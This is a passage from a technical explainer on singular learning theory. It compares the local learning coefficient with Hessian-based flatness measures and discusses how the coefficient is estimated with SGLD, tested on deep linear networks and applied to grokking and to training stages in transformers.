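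When m is 1, halving a small tolerance ε requires about λ more bits, because V(ε/2)/V(ε) approaches 2^(−λ). So 2λ acts like the number of constrained directions, although it need not be a whole number.

The law concerns the *population loss*, the expected loss on new data from the same source as the training examples. It also requires this loss to be analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. ReLU networks don't generally meet this condition.

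### Losses that the Hessian cannot tell apart

For the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, substituting w₁ = √ε·s and w₂ = ε^(1/4)·t turns the condition that the loss is below ε into s² + t⁴ < 1. The area of that region in s and t is about 3.5 and doesn't depend on ε, so V(ε) ≈ 3.5 · ε^(1/2 + 1/4) and λ = 3/4. In general, a term w^(2k) contributes 1/(2k) to λ, and contributions add when the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights.

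The table compares five losses with a minimum of zero at the origin. The areas are for weights between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Rank of Hessian at the origin | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0000035 | 3/4 |
| w₁² + w₂⁶ | 1 | 0.0078 | 0.000017 | 2/3 |
| w₁² | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 0.76 | 0.080 | 1/4 |

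The three losses of rank 1 have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, so every measure computed from that Hessian is the same for all three. This includes the determinant computed after adding a constant to each eigenvalue. But at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the low-loss region of w₁² is more than 100 times as large as that of w₁² + w₂⁴.

The last row is an example from Lau and colleagues. The loss is zero along both axes. For a given w₂, |w₁| can be as large as √ε/w₂² or 1, whichever is smaller. Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the first term dominates for small ε.

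Some differences also show up in the Hessian but not in the LLC. For the loss a·w², the half-width is √(ε/a), so λ is 1/2 for every positive a. Raising a from 0.01 to 10,000 makes the minimum a million times as sharp but changes only the constant c, not λ.

### The learning coefficient in the Bayesian evidence

The evidence for a model includes the integral of e^(−nL) over the weights, where n is the number of examples. If we measure L from its minimum and group the weights by loss, this integral equals

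n ∫ e^(−nε) V(ε) dε.

Substituting V(ε) = cε^λ gives a constant times n^(−λ). In effect, n examples set a tolerance of about 1/n. The *free energy*, which is minus the logarithm of the evidence, is therefore

nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows,

where L(w*) is now the training loss at the minimum w*. For a regular model, λ log n is the (d/2) log n of Laplace's method, and the determinant of the Hessian is among the bounded terms. Lau and colleagues point out that Laplace's formula has no meaning for a network whose Hessian has zero eigenvalues.

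A lower free energy means more posterior probability, so the posterior can favour a worse fit if its λ is smaller. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) calculates this trade-off for a small network. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two numbers and estimates the inputs from them. Its output is relu(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases. Each column of W represents one input as a point in the plane, and at several critical points of the loss these points form regular polygons.

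| Critical point | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth bias negative | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias positive | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

We can find these values of λ by counting the constrained directions, meaning those in which a small change to the parameters changes the loss, and halving the total. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating the whole polygon never changes the loss. At the pentagon with a negative sixth bias, the network ignores the sixth input and always outputs zero for it. Small changes to that input's two weights and bias therefore don't change the loss either, which leaves 14 constrained directions and a λ of 7. At the hexagon only the rotation is free, which leaves 17 constrained directions and a λ of 8.5.

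With these numbers, nL + λ log n is lowest for the pentagon with a negative sixth bias up to roughly 450 examples, and for the hexagon beyond that. The omitted terms can shift the crossover. The pentagon with a positive bias never has the lowest total, because the hexagon has the same λ and a lower loss. In this model λ matches an ordinary idea of complexity, since the network with the smallest λ represents five inputs instead of six.

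### Why a change of coordinates leaves λ the same

A smooth invertible change of coordinates stretches or shrinks each small piece of weight space. Near a minimum, the factor by which volume changes lies between two positive constants. The new volume V_new(ε) is therefore between those constants times V(ε), so it shrinks with the same exponent and multiplicity.

For the loss Σwᵢ² with ten weights, changing coordinates to u = 3w multiplies the low-loss volume by 3¹⁰ = 59,049 at every tolerance, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) is 5 in both coordinate systems. Lau and colleagues' proof that the LLC stays the same therefore depends on taking the limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

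The proof also covers rescaling, which is a smooth invertible map from one neighbourhood in weight space to another. In the two-weight network, the loss near a minimum is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². In the coordinates u = w₁w₂ and w₁, the loss becomes ½(u − 1)², so λ is 1/2 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and at every other minimum, however sharp. λ is also 1/2 at both equivalent settings in the small attention example.

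However, some settings of the weights compute the same function without any smooth map connecting their neighbourhoods. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give an example in a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs. The network copies the first input to the first output, which requires only one hidden unit. λ is 7 if the spare unit has zero incoming weights but a nonzero outgoing weight, and 10.5 if it has a nonzero incoming weight but zero outgoing weights. The first value is lower because setting the unit's 3 incoming weights to zero constrains fewer weights than setting its 10 outgoing weights to zero.

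Therefore λ depends on the particular weights as well as the function they compute. We could instead use the smallest λ among all the weights that compute the function, which depends only on the function, the architecture and the data distribution. A Bayesian learner favours the weights with this smallest λ as the amount of data grows, but other training methods may find others.

### What the rank of the Hessian says about λ

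If r is the rank of the Hessian at a minimum and d is the number of weights, then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

Muta and Imaizumi use the *splitting lemma* for the lower bound. It provides smooth coordinates in which the loss is |u|² plus a non-negative function of v, where u has r entries and v has d − r. Every point with a loss below ε then has |u|² below ε. The volume of the set of such points is therefore at most a constant times ε^(r/2), so λ is at least r/2.

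*The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, a 2024 post by Lucius Bushnaq, proves the upper bound using the evidence integral, but the bound also follows from the volume of the low-loss region. Let u be the coordinates along the r curved directions and v the coordinates along the d − r directions without curvature. Along the v directions, the loss can't have a cubic leading term, since a cubic would be negative on one side of the minimum. A mixed term such as uv² is at most ½(u² + v⁴). Close to the minimum, the loss is therefore at most a constant times |u|² + |v|⁴. The low-loss region contains a box whose sides are proportional to √ε in r directions and to ε^(1/4) in the other d − r, so λ can't exceed r/2 + (d − r)/4.

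Among the losses in the table, w₁² has the lowest λ that its rank allows and w₁² + w₂⁴ has the highest. Muta and Imaizumi's linear network falls in between when all the weights of its spare unit are zero. The Hessian then has rank 12, which limits λ to between 6 and 9.5, and λ is 7.

The bounds are close together only when few eigenvalues are zero. With a million weights and a Hessian of rank 1,000, the learning coefficient could be anywhere from 500 to 250,250. If the fourth-order terms also vanish in the flat directions, the 4 in the upper bound becomes a 6, but checking this requires higher derivatives, which take a lot of computation in a large network.

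*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives a much tighter upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations. Suppose the network has one input, one output and 100 hidden tanh units without biases, the true function is zero, and all 200 weights are zero. The Taylor series of tanh contains the powers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. In this case, the bound on 2λ is the number of these powers that can be added, starting from the smallest, before the total exceeds the number of incoming weights, 100. The first ten powers sum to exactly 100 (1 + 3 + … + 19), so 2λ is at most 10 and λ is at most 5.

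The Hessian at that point is zero, so its rank limits λ only to at most 50. A regular model with 200 weights would have a λ of 100. Kurumadani reports that the bound matches earlier exact results for networks with one input. With more inputs, it can be higher than the true λ.

### How λ limits the number of nearby functions

Muta and Imaizumi also connect λ to a count of functions. Take all the weights within a small distance δ of a global minimum, and consider how the loss on each possible example varies with the weights. The *covering number* is the fewest settings needed so that every other setting in the neighbourhood matches one of them to within τ on practically every example. They prove that it is at most

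[1 + 2K/(τ − ρ)]^(2λ),

where K is a constant and ρ is proportional to δ². A small λ therefore means that the neighbourhood contains few distinguishable patterns of loss. This is closer to a statement about functions than a volume of weights is, but it applies only when τ is larger than ρ.

The proof first derives the bound with the Hessian's rank r as the exponent, then replaces r with 2λ, which is at least as large. Keeping r would therefore give an equal or tighter bound, so the result doesn't show that λ contains useful information beyond the rank.

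They also derive an upper bound on the generalisation gap, whose main term is 96√(2λKB/n), where B is the largest possible loss. If K and B are both 1 and λ is 500, this term falls below 1 only when n exceeds 9.2 million examples. With fewer examples the bound is uninformative, because the loss can't exceed 1.

### When the exponent matters more than the curvature

Lau and colleagues describe the curvature constant c as less significant than the exponent λ. This is true in the limit of unlimited data, since λ log n keeps growing while the contribution of c stays fixed. With finite data, we can compare the two contributions directly.

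A difference of 1/4 in λ changes the free energy by ¼ log n, and multiplying the curvature in one direction by k changes it by ½ log k. These changes are equal when k = √n. At 10,000 examples, a difference of 1/4 in λ therefore has the same effect as a 100-fold change in one curvature, and at 100 million examples, the same effect as a 10,000-fold change.

Curvature can change in many directions at once. If 1,000 directions each become ten times as sharp, the free energy rises by ½ × 1,000 × ln 10, or about 1,151 nats. At 10,000 examples, λ would have to rise by about 125 to have the same effect, which means constraining 250 directions that had been free. So the λ term doesn't automatically outweigh the curvature term in a large network. Replacing curvature with λ avoids the dependence on coordinates but discards a term that may be large at realistic amounts of data.

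### Nearly flat directions and finite data

The definition of λ takes the tolerance to zero, where even a tiny curvature counts in full. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the exponent at a chosen tolerance instead:

λ(ε) = the slope of log V(ε) against log ε.

One example is the loss k²w² + w⁴, where k is small. Both terms equal k⁴ at w = k. When the tolerance ε is well above k⁴, the quartic term dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/4. When ε is well below k⁴, the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/2. If k is 0.01, the change comes around a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about 100 million examples.

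The limiting λ and λ(ε) could differ greatly in the CIFAR-10 network that Kühn and Rosenow studied. If only the 384 directions from rescaling and the softmax are exactly flat, and the other 410,496 have at least a little curvature, the limiting λ is about 205,000. At a tolerance too coarse for the bulk to matter, λ(ε) could be closer to 450, half the number of strongly curved directions. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of tolerance an open problem and suggest, for example, using the typical difference between training runs.

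They raise two other difficulties. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but real networks are often not at one. Also, two networks can have the same average loss but make different predictions, so the low-loss region can include networks that compute different functions. To avoid both problems, they replace the loss with the average squared difference between the original network's outputs and its outputs after the weights are changed. This *behavioural loss* is always at its minimum at the original weights, and it is zero only if the outputs match on all the training inputs. Using it brings λ closer to describing the function the network computes, though only on those inputs.

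In the post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's law holds for a fixed network given enough data, but objects that this could require, in the worst case, a number of examples exponential in the number of weights. He also argues that exact degeneracy is fragile, because almost any small imperfection in how the network represents the true function gives the flat directions some curvature. With unlimited data, the network would then behave like a regular model, apart from symmetries built into its architecture.

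One of Vaintrob's examples is a two-layer linear network that must reproduce a given matrix. Singular learning theory gives a simple answer if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the others are well above zero. In trained networks, however, the singular values of weight matrices roughly follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 100th value is 0.16 times the largest and the 1,000th is 0.06 times the largest, with no gap between them. Vaintrob argues that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong free energy, even to a first approximation, though he omits much of the mathematics.

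Vaintrob's other example is a network that learns modular addition. According to a mean-field analysis he cites, each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the leading term of the free energy comes from that distribution instead of from a singular point. He values measurements of λ(ε) but objects to explaining them by exact singularities, and his examples don't show that the measurements are useless.

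### Whether counting free directions is enough

Some critics think that most of the theory's useful content needs no algebraic geometry. In *My impression of singular learning theory*, Ege Erdil imagines a network whose weights can take only finitely many values, so we can count the weight settings that compute each function. If a large share of settings compute a function, we need few bits to specify it, and a learner that samples settings at random is more likely to find it. Erdil adds that networks kept working as engineers reduced the numerical precision of the weights, so their generalisation can't depend on exactly smooth geometry.

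One commenter on the post replied that the volume definition of λ is essentially the same idea and requires only calculus, although calculating λ requires algebraic geometry. Another gave the example of the function w₁w₂x with a target of zero, whose loss is w₁²w₂². Every point on the two axes computes the zero function, so counting the parameter settings that compute each function can't distinguish the crossing point (0, 0) from (0, 1), while singular learning theory favours the crossing point. Erdil answered that treating nearby functions as the same recovers this preference, and he questioned why it should matter which of several equivalent settings a network uses.

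The preference is weak in this example. The low-loss area around the crossing is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ is 1/2 both there and at (0, 1), and only the multiplicity differs. Counting free directions also gives the right λ for the polygons in the toy model. It fails for w₁² + w₂⁴, for the linear network whose spare unit has only zero weights, and for Kurumadani's tanh network, where higher-order terms determine λ. Researchers don't know how often trained networks end up near points like these.

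For the complexity of the learned function, Erdil's count per function is more direct than a local exponent, but both depend on the architecture. Lau and colleagues show how far this dependence can go with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the squared error grows like (1 − w)², so the identity has a λ of 1/2. Near w = 0 it grows like w¹⁶, so the lookup table has a λ of only 1/16, although it takes far more bits to describe. The example is contrived, and Lau and colleagues suspect that λ may be a better guide in neural networks, where the weights act more like a program's source code than a setting that blends two ready-made functions. They offer no proof and leave this possibility to future work.

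## Estimating the learning coefficient and comparing it with curvature

Statisticians know the exact learning coefficient for only a few kinds of model. For trained networks, researchers use an estimator introduced by Lau and colleagues, which randomly samples weights near their trained values and measures how much the loss rises on average. The true coefficient does not depend on the size of the non-zero curvatures, but the estimate does, to a degree that varies with the sampler's settings.

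### How the estimator works

Suppose we draw weights near a minimum w* with probability proportional to e^(−bK), where K is the rise in loss above the minimum and b is a positive number. If the volume of weights with a rise below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the average rise is

∫ ε · e^(−bε) ε^(λ−1) dε / ∫ e^(−bε) ε^(λ−1) dε = λ/b.

Multiplying the average rise by b therefore gives λ.

Lau and colleagues set b to n/log n, where n is the number of training examples, instead of the b = n of the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Dividing by log n is like raising the temperature of a physical system, and lets the weights move farther. The choice comes from Watanabe, who proved in 2013 that, under the conditions of singular learning theory, the estimate at this temperature is correct on average as n grows.

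The theory also restricts the weights to a bounded region around w*. A sampler can't easily respect a hard boundary, so the practical version pulls the weights back towards w* with a strength γ. It draws weights with probability proportional to

exp[−bL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²].

In a direction that doesn't affect the loss, the typical distance from w* is 1/√γ, which is 1 for γ = 1 and 0.1 for γ = 100. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate still approaches the true coefficient for suitable values of γ, but they have no proof.

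They draw the weights with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. Each step changes the weights by

(s/2)[−b∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance s,

where s is the step size and a random batch of examples supplies the gradient. After discarding the early steps, they average the loss over the remaining ones, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by b. With 60,000 examples, b is 5,453, so an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 55.

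### What it returns on a quadratic loss

We can work out the estimate exactly when the loss is quadratic. Let hᵢ be the Hessian eigenvalues, since λ now stands for the learning coefficient. In a direction with curvature h, the sampled weights have variance 1/(bh + γ), so the average rise in loss is ½h/(bh + γ). Multiplying by b and adding up the directions gives

estimate = ½ Σᵢ bhᵢ/(bhᵢ + γ).

This is half the effective dimension, with the constant c equal to γ/b. The table shows each direction's contribution for three curvatures and 10,000 examples.

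| Curvature | True contribution | Estimate, γ = 1 | Estimate, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5000 | 0.4995 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.4578 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0490 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.96 |

The estimate depends on curvature in directions where h is not much larger than γ/b. With γ = 100, it would take about 17 million examples for the shallowest direction in the table to contribute half of its true share.

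A large γ also hides the higher-order behaviour the learning coefficient is supposed to capture. For a loss of w⁴ and 10,000 examples, the estimate is 0.247 with γ = 1, close to the true value of ¼, but only 0.10 with γ = 100. A quadratic direction with curvature 0.023 also gives 0.10 with γ = 100, although its true coefficient is ½.

The estimate still has an advantage over the Hessian trace, which a few very steep directions can dominate. The sampler moves less in steep directions, so each contributes about ½ to the estimate however steep it is.

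### Why the length of the run matters

The steepest direction limits the step size, just as it limits the learning rate in gradient descent. Shallow directions then need many steps before the weights have spread out fully. On a quadratic loss, after T steps, a direction contributes

½ · bh/(bh + γ) · [1 − e^(−sT(bh + γ))].

If the run is short, the bracket is close to sT(bh + γ), so the contribution is about ½bsT·h, which is proportional to the curvature. The total contribution of the shallow directions is therefore proportional to their share of the Hessian trace.

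Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and about 3,000 steps for ResNet18, a residual network trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. By the formula, a direction needs a curvature of 0.0002 to contribute half of its ½ in an unlimited run, but about 0.25 in a run of 3,000 steps. A direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.014 in 3,000 steps, compared with 0.49 in an unlimited run. These figures are rough, because the real loss isn't quadratic and random batches add further noise, but they suggest that the length of the run can matter far more than γ.

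Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate of the learning coefficient. They also advise checking the step size with the *acceptance probability* from a related sampling method. This probability falls when the steps are too large to be accurate, and they aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

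### Tests against exact values

Deep linear networks provide the best test, because Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficient in 2024.

Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights. They tested 54 to 100 networks at each of six sizes, with up to 40 hidden layers and widths of up to 3,000. To vary the degeneracy, they gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reduced. The estimated learning coefficients followed the exact values closely over the whole range, both at a known global minimum and at weights that SGD had found.

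Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all global minima, whereas the test used randomly chosen minima. Lau and colleagues expect little difference but are not certain. In some runs the sampler diverged and produced no estimate.

These networks are probably easier to measure than ordinary trained ones. Their inputs had a variance of about 33, and most of their weights were drawn with a variance of 1. In a wide network, these variances make most of the constrained directions much steeper than γ/b. The curvatures of a trained network can shrink towards zero without a gap, so the estimate depends much more on where the cut-off falls.

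In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) used deep linear networks as a benchmark for samplers. They generated weights with different amounts of degeneracy within the same network, so a sampler can't do well just by responding to the network's size. They compared five samplers on models with up to about 100 million weights. The best was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients. This lets it take longer steps in shallow directions without becoming unstable in steep ones.

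They also point out that no existing theorem explains why these samplers work on degenerate losses. The usual guarantees require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, but a linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N in the weights. For the loss w⁴ with sb = 0.01, ignoring the noise and the pull towards w*, each step multiplies w by 1 − 0.02w². If w starts at 11, its next two values are −15.6 and 60.6, and it keeps moving farther from the minimum. In practice, the sampler starts at the minimum and usually stays near it, which may be why the local estimates are still useful.

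### Estimates for image networks

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and changed one training setting at a time, with five runs for each value. They tried learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most cases, so it can't be used to tell these networks apart.

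Higher learning rates and smaller batches also tend to lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue, so these results don't separate the learning coefficient from curvature. The weight decay results are more informative, because stronger weight decay lowered the estimated learning coefficient, whereas in Granziol's experiments it raised the Hessian measures while improving generalisation. The two sets of experiments used different networks, so this is only indirect evidence that the estimate behaves differently from curvature.

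In another experiment, they trained a ReLU network with 1.86 million weights on handwritten digits, 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD. Entropy-SGD is designed to minimise the local free energy, so they expected it to find less complex solutions. Its networks did have lower estimated learning coefficients, though both groups had values of around 1,000, a tiny fraction of the number of weights.

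Since b is 5,453 here, an estimate of 1,000 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.18. A network with a loss of 0.18 typically gives the correct digit a probability of about 83%, so the sampled networks predict noticeably worse than the trained one. The estimate describes how volume grows at roughly that tolerance, but λ is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, so the true coefficient may not be near 1,000. If every direction apart from the exact symmetries had even a tiny curvature, the true coefficient would be about 930,000.

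### Does rescaling change the estimate?

Lau and colleagues also rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimated learning coefficient stayed the same to within sampling error. But rescaling makes some directions extremely steep, so the ordinary sampler would have needed impractically small steps. They instead gave each layer its own step size, set by hand from the known rescaling factor. In practice nobody knows this factor, so the sampler would have to adapt its step sizes as it runs.

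Even with a perfect sampler, rescaling can change the estimate when γ/b is large. In the network w₂·relu(w₁x), the true coefficient is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The quadratic formula gives 0.4998 at the first point and 0.5000 at the second when γ/b is 0.001, but 0.33 and 0.495 when γ/b is 1.

Researchers have used values of γ/b that large. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) replaces n/log n with m/log m, where m is the batch size, because a large b forces the sampler to take very small steps. For a language model with batches of 100, b is 21.7. With γ = 100, γ/b is 4.6, so a direction with curvature 4.6 contributes only half of its true share.

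### Stages that the Hessian misses

Hoogland and colleagues compared the estimate with curvature throughout training. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on sequences of examples, with a new linear rule for each sequence. To predict well, the network had to work out the rule from the earlier examples. They plotted the estimate against training time, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then compared the resulting five stages with changes in the network.

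| Stage | Training steps | Changes in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier examples |
| 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learns to use the earlier examples |
| 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
| 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier normalisation layers |
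| 5 | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

The Hessian trace and largest eigenvalue showed only one of the four boundaries. Early in stage 2, they rose with the learning coefficient estimate. From about step 20,000, they fell while the estimate was still rising. Both fell early in stage 3, and the curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000.

This comparison is circular as a test of which measure detects stages better, because the stage boundaries are defined as the points where the estimate levels off. If we instead defined them as the turning points of the curvature, there would be a boundary near step 20,000 that the estimate would miss.

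The changes in the network provide a fairer test, because they don't depend on the estimate. They support the first two boundaries well, but both are also clearly visible in the loss. The boundary between stages 3 and 4 has weaker support, because similar changes occur on both sides of it. Hoogland and colleagues also looked for these changes after marking the stages, and a similar search around step 20,000 might have found something that matches the curvature.

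Where the boundaries fall also depends on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as level. However, five training runs with different random seeds gave much the same stages.

The disagreement between the two measures doesn't show that the estimate contains information absent from the Hessian, because a change in the Hessian's eigenvalues alone can produce it. In this experiment the loss gradient and the pull towards w* had equal weight, so γ/b was 1. Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 1, which later become 30, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The trace rises from 13 to 30.3, while the quadratic formula for the estimate falls from 1.20 to 0.62. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the largest eigenvalues dominate the Hessian measures they used. Comparing the estimate with the effective dimension, calculated with the same γ/b, would show how much of the difference comes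 from higher-order terms.

### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked both measures during this process in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by p). Each network had one hidden layer of units that square their input. In the main experiment, they used p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

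The estimated learning coefficient and the Hessian trace both peaked before the networks began to generalise, then fell together. After training and validation accuracy stopped changing, the estimate kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that continued training simplified the representation while making the remaining constrained directions steeper.

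These networks used squared error, whose second derivative with respect to the outputs is constant, so changes in confidence can't explain the rise in the trace by altering that derivative. But eigenvalue changes like those in the four-eigenvalue example could produce the same divergence without any higher-order degeneracy. Both measures also kept changing after the networks' classifications had stopped changing, so they partly describe how the weights implement a classifier.

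Cullen and colleagues also derive exact coefficients for these networks. With K hidden units, the coefficient of a typical network that has learned the task is

λ = ½K(3p − 1).

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the learning coefficient is 80,896, compared with 81,408 for a regular model with the same number of weights (162,816). The difference arises because each hidden unit has one rescaling direction. The coefficient is smaller if the network effectively uses fewer distinct units.

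The coefficient derived for a network that has only memorised its training data is between 2,783 and 27,136. This is lower than the value for a typical network that generalises, which seems to contradict the fall in the estimates during grokking. However, the two values aren't directly comparable, because the calculation for memorisation holds the first layer fixed. The formula for a typical generalising network would give a value below 27,136 only if the network used at most 343 distinct units. The estimates are therefore better evidence of the fall than these formulas.

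In the experiments, the final estimate rose roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units, as the formula predicts, even though networks of every width learned the task. A network twice as wide can therefore have about twice the learning coefficient λ while giving the same answers. This rules out using λ to compare the complexity of functions learned by networks of different sizes.

### When the two measures agree

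Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, compared ordinary SGD with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix and so takes longer steps in directions that have little effect on the predictions. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on images of digits and clothing, and found that natural gradient descent gave both a higher estimated learning coefficient and a higher Hessian trace than SGD.

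In another experiment, they trained a network with SGD until the estimate was stable, then continued from the same weights with either SGD or natural gradient descent. The estimate often rose with natural gradient descent but stayed steady or rose more slowly with SGD. Raising SGD's learning rate a hundredfold didn't increase the estimate, so larger steps alone don't explain the difference.

The two measures ranked the training methods in the same order, so the trace would have been enough for that comparison. During training, however, the estimate levelled off while the trace kept falling. Increasing confidence could explain this, since it lowers the curvature of the loss these networks used. The trace falls in proportion to the curvature, but each steep direction continues to add about ½ to the estimate until its curvature approaches γ/b.

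### Negative estimates

The estimate can be negative even though the learning coefficient can't. The estimate uses the loss at the trained weights as its baseline, and the sampler may find nearby weights with a lower loss. If the loss at the trained weights is Δ above the nearby minimum, and the sampler reaches that minimum, the estimate is too low by bΔ. With a million examples, b is 72,382, so an excess loss of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 724.

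A stronger pull towards w* keeps the sampler close, but it also means the sampler explores less of the loss landscape. Shorter runs have a similar drawback. For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings for all the networks in each comparison and removed negative and diverging estimates by hand. They report that these were too rare to affect the overall pattern.

Although the theory defines λ only at a minimum, Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when γ was large enough. They call the reason an open problem and suggest that the estimate may be the learning coefficient of a different function that has a critical point at the current weights. The estimate may also just measure the average rise in loss within the small region that γ allows.

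Different samplers can give similar estimates that are all wrong. On a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower method that uses the full dataset at each step and corrects its numerical errors. The two gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, which shows that using random batches had little effect on the estimates. But both methods used the same γ, so the comparison can't reveal errors that γ causes. For the deep nonlinear networks used in practice, there are no exact values to check against.

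### Skalse's objection

Even a perfect estimate of the learning coefficient λ would not settle what a low value implies about the learned function. In the 2023 post *My criticism of singular learning theory*, Joar Skalse objected that it is tautological to explain a network's bias toward simple functions by its bias toward a low λ. The explanation works only if functions with a low λ are also simple by some independent standard.

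Lau and colleagues accept this point. They describe λ as a measure of how much information it takes to steer a particular model towards particular weights, not of the complexity of the task itself. λ can differ between architectures that perform the same task, as it does between the modular addition networks of different widths. They suspect that the two kinds of complexity are still related in neural networks. Testing this would require measuring each function's complexity independently and comparing it with λ across networks of the same architecture.

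## Measuring complexity by volume, compression and behaviour

Researchers have tried measuring complexity without second derivatives or a volume exponent. They have used how often random weights produce the learned function, how coarsely one can store the weights, how well a smaller network can imitate the function, and how steeply its outputs change with its inputs. Some of these measures use only the network's outputs, so no reparameterisation can change them, but rescaling can still change those that use the weights.

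### How often random weights give the function

Suppose we draw a network's weights from the distribution used to initialise training, and record the labels it predicts for a fixed list of inputs. *P(f)* is the probability of getting a particular list of labels, *f*. All the weights that predict those labels count towards the same *P(f)*, so rescaling a trained network or making its predictions more confident doesn't change it.

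P(f) is also a description length. A sender and receiver who share the architecture and the starting distribution can use a code in which f takes about −log₂P(f) bits. If a network makes no errors on m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new data is at most

[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

For P(f) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, m = 500 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 47%.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. They measured simplicity by approximating *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the labels. This bias can weaken in tanh networks with large starting weights, so P(f), the probability that a random network produces the function f, depends on the distribution of starting weights as well as on the function.

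Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, compared P(f) with sharpness. They began with functions of seven binary variables, which have 128 possible input combinations and 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions. To estimate P(f), they drew 10⁸ random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, those with a higher P(f) tended to have flatter minima. This result covers only the most common functions, because a sample of this size can't measure P(f) for functions much rarer than one in 10⁸.

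For images, P(f) is the probability of a list of 1,500 or more labels, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. The estimate instead relies on the fact that a very wide random network behaves like a *Gaussian process*, meaning that its outputs on any list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. P(f) is then the probability that every output has the sign that f requires, and a method called expectation propagation approximates it. The estimate therefore treats a network with 40 units per layer as if it were infinitely wide.

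They trained fully connected networks on digits and both a fully connected network and a ResNet-50 on photographs of cars and cats. To get networks that fit the same training images but generalised differently, they added varying numbers of deliberately mislabelled images to the training set. With ordinary SGD, log P(f) correlated closely with test accuracy, and sharpness correlated much more loosely. In the fully connected networks, switching to Adam, or to entropy-SGD on the digits, broke the correlation between sharpness and generalisation but left the one between P(f) and generalisation almost unchanged. With ResNet-50, Adam weakened the sharpness correlation less.

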